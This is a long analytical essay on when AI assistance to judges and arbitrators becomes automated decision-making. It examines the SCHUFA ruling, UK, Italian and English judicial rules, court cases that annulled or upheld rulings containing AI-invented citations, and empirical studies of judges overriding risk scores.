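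SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court called OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase the errors. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

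Article 22 has three conditions, and the court found that SCHUFA's scoring met them all:

1. There must be a decision. The court read this term broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. No human took part in calculating the score.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

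The court concluded that where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing it is itself an automated decision.

The court worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ how it had reached her score. The bank might have to, but be unable to because it generally does not know how the score works. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court focused on SCHUFA's effective authority rather than the bank's formal authority.

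Suppose a court's software drafts 1,000 rent judgments and the judges sign 970 of them unchanged. There is a good argument for applying SCHUFA. The draft is linked far more directly to the result than a credit score is, because it states the result. And if the draft counted as mere preparation, the court could avoid Article 22 by adding a signature.

But a signing rate is weak evidence of who decided. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 drafts are wrong. If all 30 drafts that the judges changed were among those 50, the judges missed 20 errors. If they changed 30 drafts regardless of quality, they probably missed 48 or 49. The signing rate is 97 per cent in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what the judges did when a draft was wrong, or whether they had studied the file before opening the draft.

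Another difference is that SCHUFA's score passed from one company to another, and the Court of Justice stressed the risk of circumvention where three parties are involved. A court that runs its own drafting tool is responsible for both the draft and the judgment, so the tenant at least knows whom to ask. But the gap in protection returns if the court buys the tool from a company that keeps its workings secret. A judge must also hear both sides and give reasons, whereas the bank in SCHUFA apparently did little more than read the score.

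On balance, the SCHUFA reasoning should cover drafts that judges sign without examining the case, but probably not drafts they check against the file, even if they sign those just as often. The hard cases are in between, such as when a judge reads the draft carefully but only skims the file. The court took the phrase "draws strongly" from the question put to it and set no threshold. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* points out that the phrase's practical meaning remains open.

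If a draft did count as an automated decision, it would be prohibited in principle under the court's reading of Article 22, even if the person affected never invoked the article. Article 22 allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and authorisation by law, but the first two hardly suit court proceedings, where defendants have no choice about appearing. The state would therefore need a law that authorises the automated decision and provides safeguards, including the right to bring in a human, give one's own side and contest the result.

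A payment order system could meet that standard if its governing statute authorises automation and gives the debtor a fair chance to object. The debtor would normally also be entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. Estonia's official description of its procedure might not provide enough information, because it leaves out the computer's role.

Article 22 also protects only natural persons. If the landlord in the rent claim were a company, it could not rely on the article, though its tenant could.

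### Britain moves from prohibition to safeguards

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept Article 22 in its own law, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a significant decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

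This test is better suited to the signed draft than the word "solely", because it depends on what the human contributed. A judge who signs without reading would struggle to show that her involvement was meaningful. But the consequences of failing the test are milder than in the EU. British law now generally permits solely automated decisions if the organisation informs the person, lets them comment on and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive information such as health data.

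Data protection law is therefore no longer the main obstacle to an automated judgment in England. An English court would still need legal power to issue one, and the judges have adopted a stricter policy of their own.

### Functions that belong to the judge

Under Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025, when courts use AI, the magistrate alone decides how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess the facts and evidence, and which orders to make. Until the AI Act is fully in force, the justice ministry must authorise the testing and use of AI in the ordinary courts.

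The Italian list covers most of the steps in the rent claim, including establishing the facts, interpreting the statute, applying it and choosing the remedy. It has no separate entry for finding the law or writing the reasons. An Italian judge who has decided that the email was valid notice could therefore ask a model to write up her reasons without handing over any function on the list. The case is harder if she asks the model for a judgment first and then agrees with it. Formally, she has made the decision, but the article does not specify how much of the thinking she must do before she reads the model's answer.

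In England and Wales, the main text is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which Birss issued on 9 October 2026, shortly before he was due to become Master of the Rolls, the country's most senior civil judge. It describes a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI supports judicial decision-making without replacing it. AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case" (quoted in Legal Cheek) or displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement also bars AI from assessing evidence.

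The statement also requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, however minor, and she remains fully accountable for it. This rule is demanding if "verify" has its ordinary meaning. To verify a summary of the 140-page rent file, a judge has to know what the summary left out, and she can learn that only from the file. She saves little time if she reads all 140 pages, but if she checks only the passages the summary cites, she will not find the email on page 96 that it omitted.

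The judiciary seems aware of the difficulty. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the judiciary's pilots, which covered summaries, transcripts, chronologies and document analysis, also tested how much human checking each tool needed. The statement does not set a fixed amount of checking for judges.

Birss described a stricter condition for his own work after using ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. He said he had already known the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he was an informed principal, so the software saved him typing and had little chance to influence the result. If every judge followed this practice, the line between assisting a judge and deciding the case would be fairly clear. But the practice would rule out many of the uses that save the most time, since a judge asks for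 a summary because she does not yet know what is in the file.

The statement also limits judges to approved tools, whereas the AI Act largely leaves the question of which tools they may use to the provider's declared purpose. Approved tools must store data in the United Kingdom, meet business standards of data protection and have web access switched off. A steering group chaired by the lead AI judge assesses the legal, ethical and security issues before any new product or use goes ahead. The group is the "sole route for oversight" of development, pilots and deployment, and it also receives concerns. These controls reduce the risk of leaks and unsuitable products, but a judge can still rely too much on an approved tool.

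The older guidance for individual judges, last updated in October 2025, is more specific about tasks. According to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, it treats AI as potentially useful for summarising long texts and for administration, but warns against using it for legal research or analysis. The European Commission, by contrast, has few concerns about many tools that search case law, but suggests that a tool that summarises the key arguments from hearing transcripts might be high-risk, even though in England this may be seen as ordinary summarising.

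Other judiciaries reserve similar functions for humans, with varying strictness. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, issued in July 2025, cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and encourages individual courts to set their own policies. In India, the Kerala High Court's policy of the same month forbids the state's district judges to use AI to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment, and requires courts to record each use of an AI tool. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, also insisted on human oversight in its December 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals. China's Supreme People's Court had adopted its principle that AI may only assist judges three years earlier.

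Singapore's chief justice, Sundaresh Menon, prefers a sliding scale. In a speech on 9 October 2026, summarised in the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026), he argued that judges need more restraint the closer AI comes to exercising judgment. He found the case for AI strongest for acquiring information, weaker for analysing it or proposing an outcome, and weakest for formulating the reasons. Italy's statute does not single out the reasons. Menon's order makes sense if judges test their conclusions by writing, but his scale does not set a point at which they must stop using AI.

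### Who can enforce these rules?

The AI Act and the GDPR are binding law throughout the EU, and breaches can lead to large fines, though member states decide how far to fine public bodies. Both laws limit regulators' power over courts. Under the AI Act, data protection authorities or similar bodies supervise AI systems used in justice, but they may not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. The GDPR likewise gives national data protection authorities no power over courts acting in that capacity. A regulator could investigate a company that sold a court an AI drafting tool, but could not tell a judge that she had read a draft too quickly.

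These limits protect judicial independence, since a government agency that could inspect how judges reach their decisions could also put pressure on them. The limits also leave most of the enforcement to judges. An appeal court can set aside a judgment if it finds the judge did not really decide the case, and courts in several countries have begun to hear such complaints. An Italian litigant can cite a statute in such an appeal, while an English litigant can cite the position statement, but that is a policy meant to guide senior judges and officials as they adopt AI. In *Courts*, Baroness Levitt (2025), a justice minister, answered a question in Parliament about safeguards for AI in the courts by saying that the independent judiciary had its own procedures and policies.

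Kerala's policy allows disciplinary action against those who break it, which gives it more force than most. The US guidance is interim, and UNESCO can only make recommendations. South Africa's judges resolved in July 2026 that a committee should finalise their policy, and that the policy should clearly state which uses are permitted or prohibited.

Judges can also change a policy more easily than parliament can change a statute, and senior British judges disagree about which decisions should be reserved for a human. Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026) reports that Lord Reed, the president of the UK Supreme Court, has warned that AI decisions could undermine public trust, while Sir Geoffrey Vos, Birss's predecessor, suggested that people may come to accept them in some disputes. According to the Bulgarian news report *AI искове,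 AI съдия*, Lord Sales, the court's deputy president, thinks automated rulings in low-value civil cases may become acceptable, especially if the parties agree. In a speech in May, their colleague Lord Briggs (2026) urged the profession to develop procedural rules for AI in advance, and to identify what the human elements of the process contribute before those elements erode.

### When does assistance become determination?

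Suppose a language model drafts the rent judgment, and the judge reads the draft for one minute and signs it without opening the file. The table applies each rule to that case. Several entries are predictions, because no court has settled those questions.

| Rule | Likely result | What the rule leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk, but allowed if the provider and the court meet their duties | How much checking counts as effective oversight |
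| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably an automated decision, which would need authorisation by law | How strongly a judge must rely on a draft |
| UK data protection law | Probably an automated decision, allowed with safeguards | What makes human involvement meaningful |
| Italy's Law 132 | A breach if the judge decided nothing herself | Whether agreeing with a draft is deciding |
| English position statement | A breach, because she verified nothing | What level of verification is enough |
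| Kerala's policy | Prohibited | Whether a summary that steers the judge counts |

Most of these rules can deal with a judge who does nothing, if someone finds out. They help much less with a judge who spends twenty minutes on the draft, corrects two sentences and never thinks to look for an email. She has reviewed and approved the output, and her corrections would make her involvement look meaningful, even though the model selected the facts she considered.

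The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has described this problem in a related field, the use of AI in court documents. Its final report, published on 29 October 2026, distinguishes AI that generates a document's content from AI that influences it, for example by affecting which facts someone selects or how they develop an argument. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*, the council wants a declaration that AI has neither generated nor influenced the substance of a factual witness's statement. Checking the finished text for obvious errors would not justify that declaration.

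A judge who had used a summary or a suggested chronology could not meet this standard, so it would be too strict for courts that want any help with their files. But it covers the kind of influence that a review duty can miss. Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) notes that the use of AI by judges was outside the council's terms of reference, so the council did not consider applying the standard to judgments.

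## When has a judge or arbitrator given the decision away?

A litigant who suspects that software decided the case usually has little evidence beyond the judgment itself. Several courts have ruled on such claims. They started from the rule on how much work a judge or arbitrator may leave to a human assistant, which is much older than language models.

### The rule for clerks

In 1999, the South African lawyer Peter Reynolds arbitrated a complex commercial dispute, assisted by his trainee, Dario Milo. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls that Reynolds gave him his views on the dispute and told him how to set out the award. Milo wrote a first draft, which Reynolds restructured and changed in substance before issuing it. The losing company learned about the draft from Reynolds's itemised bill and went to court, claiming that he had delegated the decision to Milo.

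In *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal asked "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues" and found no misconduct. Milo explains that the parties had agreed to an assistant who would do substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction, but the assistant must never take over the decision.

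Under this test, it does not matter who typed the words. Reynolds had formed a view before Milo began and reworked the draft afterwards, and a judge who used a language model in the same order could also pass. But the order is hard to prove. The company found out about Milo's draft only because his work appeared on a bill, and using a chatbot creates no record of hours to put on one.

### An award with five invented sources

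Centre de Santé Osman houses and cares for adults under contract to a Montreal health authority, now part of Santé Québec. It claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for August 2019 to July 2022, when it had beds available but no clients yet. The agreement required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days. According to the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the authority last refused the claim on 3 November 2021, and the notice came on 1 August 2024, about 1,000 days later.

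That was far outside the 90 days but within the three years that Quebec's Civil Code allows for a contract claim. The Code also forbids parties from setting their own limitation period. Osman's claim therefore depended on whether the 90-day clause was valid.

The parties had to pick an arbitrator from a list of ten names, and Michel Jeanniot took the case. After a half-day hearing, he upheld the clause and dismissed the claim in August 2025. He cited an article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand, three court rulings and an earlier arbitral award, none of which exist. The reference numbers of the three rulings lead to unrelated cases, and SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal information service, confirmed that the award was fictitious. Jeanniot had cited the award as proof that tribunals accept a 30-day limit in a contract. A real decision with a similar number applied a 30-day limit in the Labour Code.

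Osman and its trade association, ARIHQ, asked the Superior Court to annul Jeanniot's award on two grounds. One was that the 90-day clause was contrary to public policy. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument in April 2026, because a Quebec court may not annul an award for an error of law. He added that the province's Court of Appeal had already accepted a clause giving a contractor 120 days to give notice of a claim. Jeanniot could therefore have found a real ruling that supported much the same result.

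The other ground was that Jeanniot had broken the arbitration procedure by letting AI write the award. Santé Québec replied that the Code of Civil Procedure does not list AI use as a ground for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but held that a court must still ask whether the parties got the procedure they had chosen. Because they had chosen a person to decide, that person had to be responsible for the reasons. Sheehan noted that decision-makers often realize only while writing that their first impression was wrong, and that an arbitrator must keep his deliberations secret.

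He also relied on an old maxim, "he who decides must hear", which means that a party has had a real hearing only if the person who decides the case also heard it. Jeanniot had listened to both sides for half a day, but that would matter little if something else made the decision.

Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may use clerks, research assistants and translators, provided they keep responsibility for the reasons. He also saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool.

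### From false citations to a delegated decision

Santé Québec argued that without expert evidence, the court should not conclude that anyone had used AI or that the sources were false. Sheehan replied that a civil case requires proof only on the balance of probabilities, and that the parties had shown where the reference numbers led. Jeanniot's own reasoning cited no other authorities, and the remaining cases in the award appeared only in his summaries of the parties' arguments. Sheehan went further and concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome".

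The evidence is strong that a machine supplied the citations, but weaker that a machine made the decision. Jeanniot told Global Arbitration Review, a trade publication, that he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. The law firm Mayer Brown reports his account in its analysis of the case, *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*. An award produced that way would contain the same five false sources as one written entirely by a model.

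If Jeanniot's account is true, he was careless but exercised his own judgment on the 90-day clause, which would probably satisfy the South African test. Sheehan's result can still be defended, because an arbitrator who adds authorities without reading them skips a check that might have changed his mind. But calling that fault "delegation" would stretch the term. The term matters because a Quebec court can annul an award for a breach of procedure but not for bad law, so a party who loses because of invented precedents has a strong reason to argue that the arbitrator delegated the decision.

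A breach of procedure does not automatically lead to annulment. Sheehan weighed the nature of the breach, the harm to the integrity of the proceedings, and the effect on the award. He found the breach serious because the false sources were central to the reasoning, and he thought it likely to damage the parties' confidence in arbitration. He also found that it had probably affected the outcome significantly, since a party could reasonably believe that Jeanniot would have reconsidered if he had checked the sources.

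The finding on impact is the most doubtful of the three, because the real case law contained support for enforcing a notice clause. But one of the parties pointed out that another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently, so properly examining the law might have changed the result. Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. That arbitrator will have to consider the 90-day clause again, which gives Osman another chance.

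He also said that courts need not annul every award that contains false references or that an arbitrator drafted with AI. The result might differ if AI was used minimally or on a less important issue. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a post on the publisher's arbitration blog, predicts that the case will be useful abroad because Quebec's rule closely follows the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts enforce foreign awards. Most courts that apply the treaty require either a substantial defect or a causal link between the defect and the award. The effect of the defect also matters under English law. According to Mayer Brown, a party must show that the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion, so an award with invented citations could stand if real law supported the same conclusion.

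### Does the mistake have to matter?

The National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai allowed a bank to start insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another firm's loans. The tribunal relied on six precedents, but three did not exist and the other three did not contain the passages it attributed to them. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the Supreme Court of India declared such a ruling "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the false material had influenced it. The court said that even "an iota" of such material is enough to set a ruling aside.

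Another Indian court, the Andhra Pradesh High Court, had been more lenient. It found that a trial court had cited AI-generated rulings, but it issued a warning and decided the case on its merits, the Lokmat Times reported. The Supreme Court then took up the matter and observed that relying on such rulings might be misconduct rather than a mere error of law, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* (2026).

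The Indian rule is easy to apply, because nobody has to prove who made the decision or what effect a false citation had. It also gives judges a strong reason to check their sources. But the parties bear much of the burden. The bank said its lawyers had never cited the false precedents, which the tribunal had found through its own research. Almost two years after the tribunal's order, the bank had to return and ask for a new one. The Supreme Court asked the tribunal to decide again within two weeks if possible, and took no position on who should win.

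South African judges took nearly the opposite approach four weeks later. In the High Court case *FJL v TGO* (2026), divorced parents disagreed about whether their two children should stay at a private school. An acting judge, a practising lawyer serving temporarily as a judge, had ruled that the children should stay and that his order would apply while the father tried to appeal. The father's lawyers then listed 11 discrepancies in his judgment on enforcing the order.

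Two of the three appeal judges, Wright and Mahosi, found the enforcement order correct and declined to discuss AI. Lawyers for both parents had agreed that the discrepancies did not make the order void. Judge Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately about the errors, listing them in a table with 12 entries. Some real cases had the wrong reference, and some quotations combined passages from several judgments. One case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", did not exist. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* counts five citations of it by the acting judge. In places he had attributed the false references to the mother's junior lawyer, but both sides confirmed that the lawyer had not supplied them.

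Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the nonexistent case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She considered it improper to question him in private and said he was entitled to a proper hearing. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a breach of section 34 of the constitution, which guarantees a fair public hearing before a court. Instead, she re-examined the enforcement question under real law and reached the same result. She also sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which disciplines lawyers, because an acting judge remains enrolled as a lawyer while on the bench.

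Opperman was more cautious than Sheehan on similar evidence, partly because an appeal court can replace faulty reasoning with its own. Sheehan had no power to decide whether Osman's notice was late, so he could only leave the award in place or send the parties to another arbitrator.

### Open traces of a chatbot

A judge in Oristano, Sardinia, issued a civil judgment against a company that still contained part of a chatbot's reply, in which the chatbot offered to word a paragraph in the style of a court ruling, in line with the selected approach. The appeal court in Cagliari upheld the judgment, according to UA.News' *Court in Cagliari upholds ruling containing fragment of judge’s dialogue with AI*, which relays a report by the news site Interia. The court held that the fragment did not prove that the judge had let the chatbot interpret the law, assess the evidence or make the decision. The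 company has taken the case to Italy's Supreme Court.

The Cagliari judges drew a narrower inference than Sheehan did, and the fragment gave them some reason to. It contains an offer to write in line with a selected approach, which suggests that someone had already selected one. But the fragment does not show whether the judge selected it from options that the chatbot proposed. If the chatbot supplied only wording, the appeal ruling fits Italy's Law 132, which does not reserve the writing of reasons for the judge.

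In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling by a judge in Cartagena who had asked ChatGPT about the law while deciding whether an autistic child's family should have to pay medical fees. The court found that the chatbot had not replaced the judge, because he had reached and reasoned his decision before using it. The court could examine the exchange because he had copied the questions and answers into his ruling. A judge who removed all trace of a chatbot would probably have faced no complaint.

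In July 2025, US federal judges Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors in them. The judges later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT in Neals's chambers and a law clerk had used Perplexity in Wingate's. Both said that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. The rule for clerks is based on the assumption that a clerk's draft is the clerk's own work. A judge may be willing to rely on research by a clerk she trained but not on a chatbot's, and she can make that choice only if the clerk tells her where the research came from.

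Because Neals and Wingate withdrew the orders themselves, neither episode led to a ruling on delegation. Opperman reported finding no American case in which a judge had delegated legal reasoning to AI. Such cases may be rare, but courts can also correct a bad order without establishing how it was produced.

### When the citations are correct

The table applies three of the tests to the invented rent claim, as if each of them governed court judgments.

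| What the judge did | South Africa: did she exercise her own judgment? | Quebec: nature, integrity and effect | India: did false precedents enter the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file, decided, then let a model add two invented rulings | Yes, so the judgment stands | Depends on how central the rulings are | Yes, so a court sets the judgment aside |
| Signed a draft unread, with an invented ruling at its centre | No, and the false ruling is some evidence of it | A court probably sets the judgment aside | Yes, so a court sets the judgment aside |
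| Signed a draft unread, with correct citations throughout | No, but the text does not show it | A serious breach, but the text does not show it | No, so the judgment stands |

The Indian rule penalizes a judge who did most of her job but not one who left all of it to a better tool. The South African and Quebec tests address the right issue, but a court still needs evidence to apply them, and so far that evidence has mostly been mistakes in the written decision.

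Invented sources can reveal that an arbitrator has given the decision away, but they will become rarer as the tools improve. Suppose 1,000 arbitrators a year sign drafts without studying the case. If the model invents a source in 20 per cent of its drafts, the losing parties can find something suspicious in 200 awards. If a better model does so in 1 per cent, they can find it in only 10, although just as many arbitrators have given the decision away. Citation checkers have a similar effect. They protect the parties from invented law, but an arbitrator can verify every reference without knowing what the witnesses said.

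Errors of fact are also harder to spot than errors of citation. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out that a case does not exist, but only someone who knows the file would notice that a draft had overlooked the tenant's email. The tenant would notice, but he could not tell whether the judge had missed the email, rejected it or never looked.

A case in California shows how hard it is to prove that an arbitrator delegated a decision when the award contains no false citations. LaPaglia, a consumer who had lost an arbitration against the games company Valve, asked a federal court in April 2025 to set aside the award because the arbitrator had allegedly relied on ChatGPT. He pointed to statements in the award that did not match the record, and to the arbitrator's remarks about using ChatGPT for other writing. These facts may justify suspicion, but human arbitrators also misremember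 evidence, and using a chatbot for one text is weak evidence of using it for another. Mayer Brown describes ARIHQ as the first publicly reported case in which a court annulled an award because of AI-generated reasoning. If that is right, LaPaglia had not won on this argument by April 2026.

Evidence of how the decision-maker worked would be more useful than evidence from the text. Canadian courts have had such evidence in immigration cases. Officers use Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that displays information about applicants, and some rejected applicants claimed that it had made the decision. The Quebec Superior Court noted that the Federal Court dismissed such challenges because the evidence showed that an officer had decided.

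Parties will find it harder to get this kind of evidence from a judge or arbitrator. Sheehan treats the secrecy of deliberations as a reason not to share the decision with a machine, but that secrecy could also prevent a party from seeing what the arbitrator typed into one. Milo mentions a US court that ordered an expert to disclose the prompts he had used to select documents, but an expert is a witness, and lawyers can question witnesses about how they reached their conclusions.

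### Could appeals take care of it?

One argument against asking who made a decision is that appeal and annulment already correct the defects that affect outcomes. The losing party is not deprived of anything they were legally entitled to if a delegated judgment is right, and an appeal court can correct a wrong one without finding out whether the judge, a clerk or a chatbot made the mistake. Not asking also avoids intrusive inquiries into how judges work and spares the parties a second round of litigation that would end in the same result.

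FJL v TGO illustrates this approach. Three human judges considered the father's case, one of whom went through it again using real authorities, and the children stayed at their school throughout. Sheehan, too, accepted that an appeal court might uphold a correct decision despite a breach of procedure, though he did not have to settle the point.

The approach works less well where the parties can't appeal on points of law, as is usual in arbitration. If Jeanniot's five sources had been real but irrelevant, Osman would probably have had no remedy. Appeals are also too expensive for many small claims. Even when someone does appeal, the judges may not look closely enough. In the Indian insolvency case, the appeal tribunal listed the six precedents in its own judgment, failed to notice the problem with them, and upheld the ruling. The problem was discovered only at the Supreme Court.

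An appeal court in Quebec corrects errors of law, but it overturns a finding of fact only for a manifest and decisive error. This deference is justified because the first judge heard the witnesses and weighed the evidence. If she signed a draft without doing that work, the appeal court is deferring to an assessment that no human made. It could examine the evidence afresh, as Opperman did with the law, but it would need a reason to suspect a problem, and a fluent draft with accurate citations would not provide one.

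## Do human reviewers correct the machine or follow it?

Laws and court policies that require human review are based on the assumption that it reduces the machine's errors. Researchers have tested this mostly on American judges who see a risk score when they set bail or pass sentence. Whether review reduces errors depends on how often reviewers catch the machine's mistakes and how often they replace correct answers with wrong ones.

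### When review reduces errors

Suppose a machine gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A reviewer fixes a share *d* of those errors and wrongly overrides a share *w* of the correct outputs. After her review, the share of cases that are wrong is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w.

Review therefore reduces errors only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·w. For example, a machine might err in 10 per cent of cases (e), while its reviewer fixes 30 per cent of its errors (d) but wrongly overrides 5 per cent of its correct outputs (w). In 1,000 cases, the machine makes 100 errors and the reviewer fixes 30 of them, but she also wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 correct outputs. That leaves 115 errors, so review raises the error rate from 10 to 11.5 per cent.

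When a decision has only two possible results, such as release or detention, the condition is that more than half of the overrides must be right. Here only 30 out of 75 are. The condition also becomes harder to meet as machines improve. If the machine errs in 2 per cent of cases, even a reviewer who catches every error does more harm than good once she wrongly overrides more than about 2 per cent of the correct outputs.

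The formula gives every error the same weight, but a court may consider some errors worse than others. Review that prevents some wrongful detentions could be worth having even if it adds a larger number of wrongful releases. The formula also works only if people agree on what counts as an error, which is less obvious for a criminal sentence than for an interest calculation.

### Bail in Kentucky

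Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In June 2011, the state required judges to consider the score and recommended that they set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, according to an account in The Intercept (2020) of research by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson. She said judges "were going back to their prior ways".

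Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same reform to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of a recommendation. Judges could already see each defendant's risk level before June 2011. After that, low and moderate levels came with advice to be lenient, while high levels did not. Albright compared how decisions changed for defendants whose risk levels came with this advice and for those whose levels did not, and also examined defendants on either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk.

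Lenient decisions rose by about 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of that rise may have come from judges who had ignored the scores until the reform required them to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the rest, she attributed a 30 to 40 per cent increase in lenient decisions in borderline cases to the recommendation itself. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges can easily see without software that such people are low-risk, so the recommendation must have influenced them in some way other than by giving them information.

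Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone on her own initiative takes the blame if that person commits a crime, but a judge who follows official advice shares the blame with whoever designed it. Albright's findings are compatible with Stevenson's, since Albright's data end in 2013 and much of the effect had faded by 2016.

Judges overrode the tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same level of risk. The power to override can therefore create disparities between people whom the tool treats alike. But removing that power would not make outcomes neutral, because a score that counts past arrests or convictions also reflects whom the police chose to stop.

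### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began to use a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders who scored just on either side of the cut-off for being recommended for diversion from jail or prison. These offenders pose almost the same risk, so any sharp difference in their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of all offenders recommended for diversion.

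Stevenson and Doleac also compared offenders covered by the reform with those it left out, before and after it began. Judges shifted jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones, while the total for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. If the scores had improved the judges' predictions, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

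Judges' treatment of the young explains much of this. Young people reoffend more often, so age has a large weight in the score, but judges have long regarded youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, the probability of incarceration for young offenders would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. In the published version, which has the same title, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concluded that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but led to longer sentences for the young.

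Whether those departures were mistakes depends on the purpose of sentencing. A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old because he is less to blame than a 40-year-old is pursuing an aim that the score leaves out. Counting her decision as a wrong override assumes that only the risk of reoffending matters.

Other departures are harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac found that racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool seemed to influence judges most, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. They found no evidence that the tool had widened disparities across the state as a whole, although they could not rule out a moderate effect on sentence length.

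Another result in the study supports Albright's idea of cover. Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders that could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences for that group fell overall. Judges told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than jailing someone who would not have reoffended, so a low score may have protected judges who already wanted to be lenient.

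### A randomised trial

Neither state gave out scores at random, so another change could explain part of these results. Imai, Greiner and colleagues ran the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, with a sample of 1,891. They tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up points for nine factors to predict whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that judges who received the PSA's advice followed it 70 per cent of the time. But these judges were not significantly better or worse than judges without the advice at avoiding harsh bail for people who would not reoffend, or lenient bail for people who would. This held for men and women and across racial groups.

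The 70 per cent figure is weak evidence of influence. Most defendants are candidates for release, so a judge who never saw the score would still agree with it in many cases. The comparison with the control group measures the score's effect, and the trial found no effect distinguishable from chance.

A small effect could still exist. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the main outcomes occurred in close to 30 per cent of cases. If the trial had about 945 cases in each group, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 4 percentage points by a rough calculation. The trial therefore makes a large improvement or deterioration unlikely, but it would probably not have detected a change of 2 points in either direction.

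Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also analysed the trial, found that the PSA's recommendations alone were wrong more often than judges deciding without them, and that the tool recommended cash bail too often. If so, judges who followed it more closely would have made worse decisions, and the null result does not mean that the judges wasted good advice.

### Do overrides improve on the algorithm?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) came closest to measuring whether overrides are right. It studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that had used a risk tool since the mid-2000s. The judges could release or detain against the tool's advice for any reason. They overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations overall, including 12 per cent of those to release and more than half of those to detain.

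A judge may override the tool because she thinks it has misjudged a defendant, or because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers. To remove differences in strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. They then compared misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) in the two groups.

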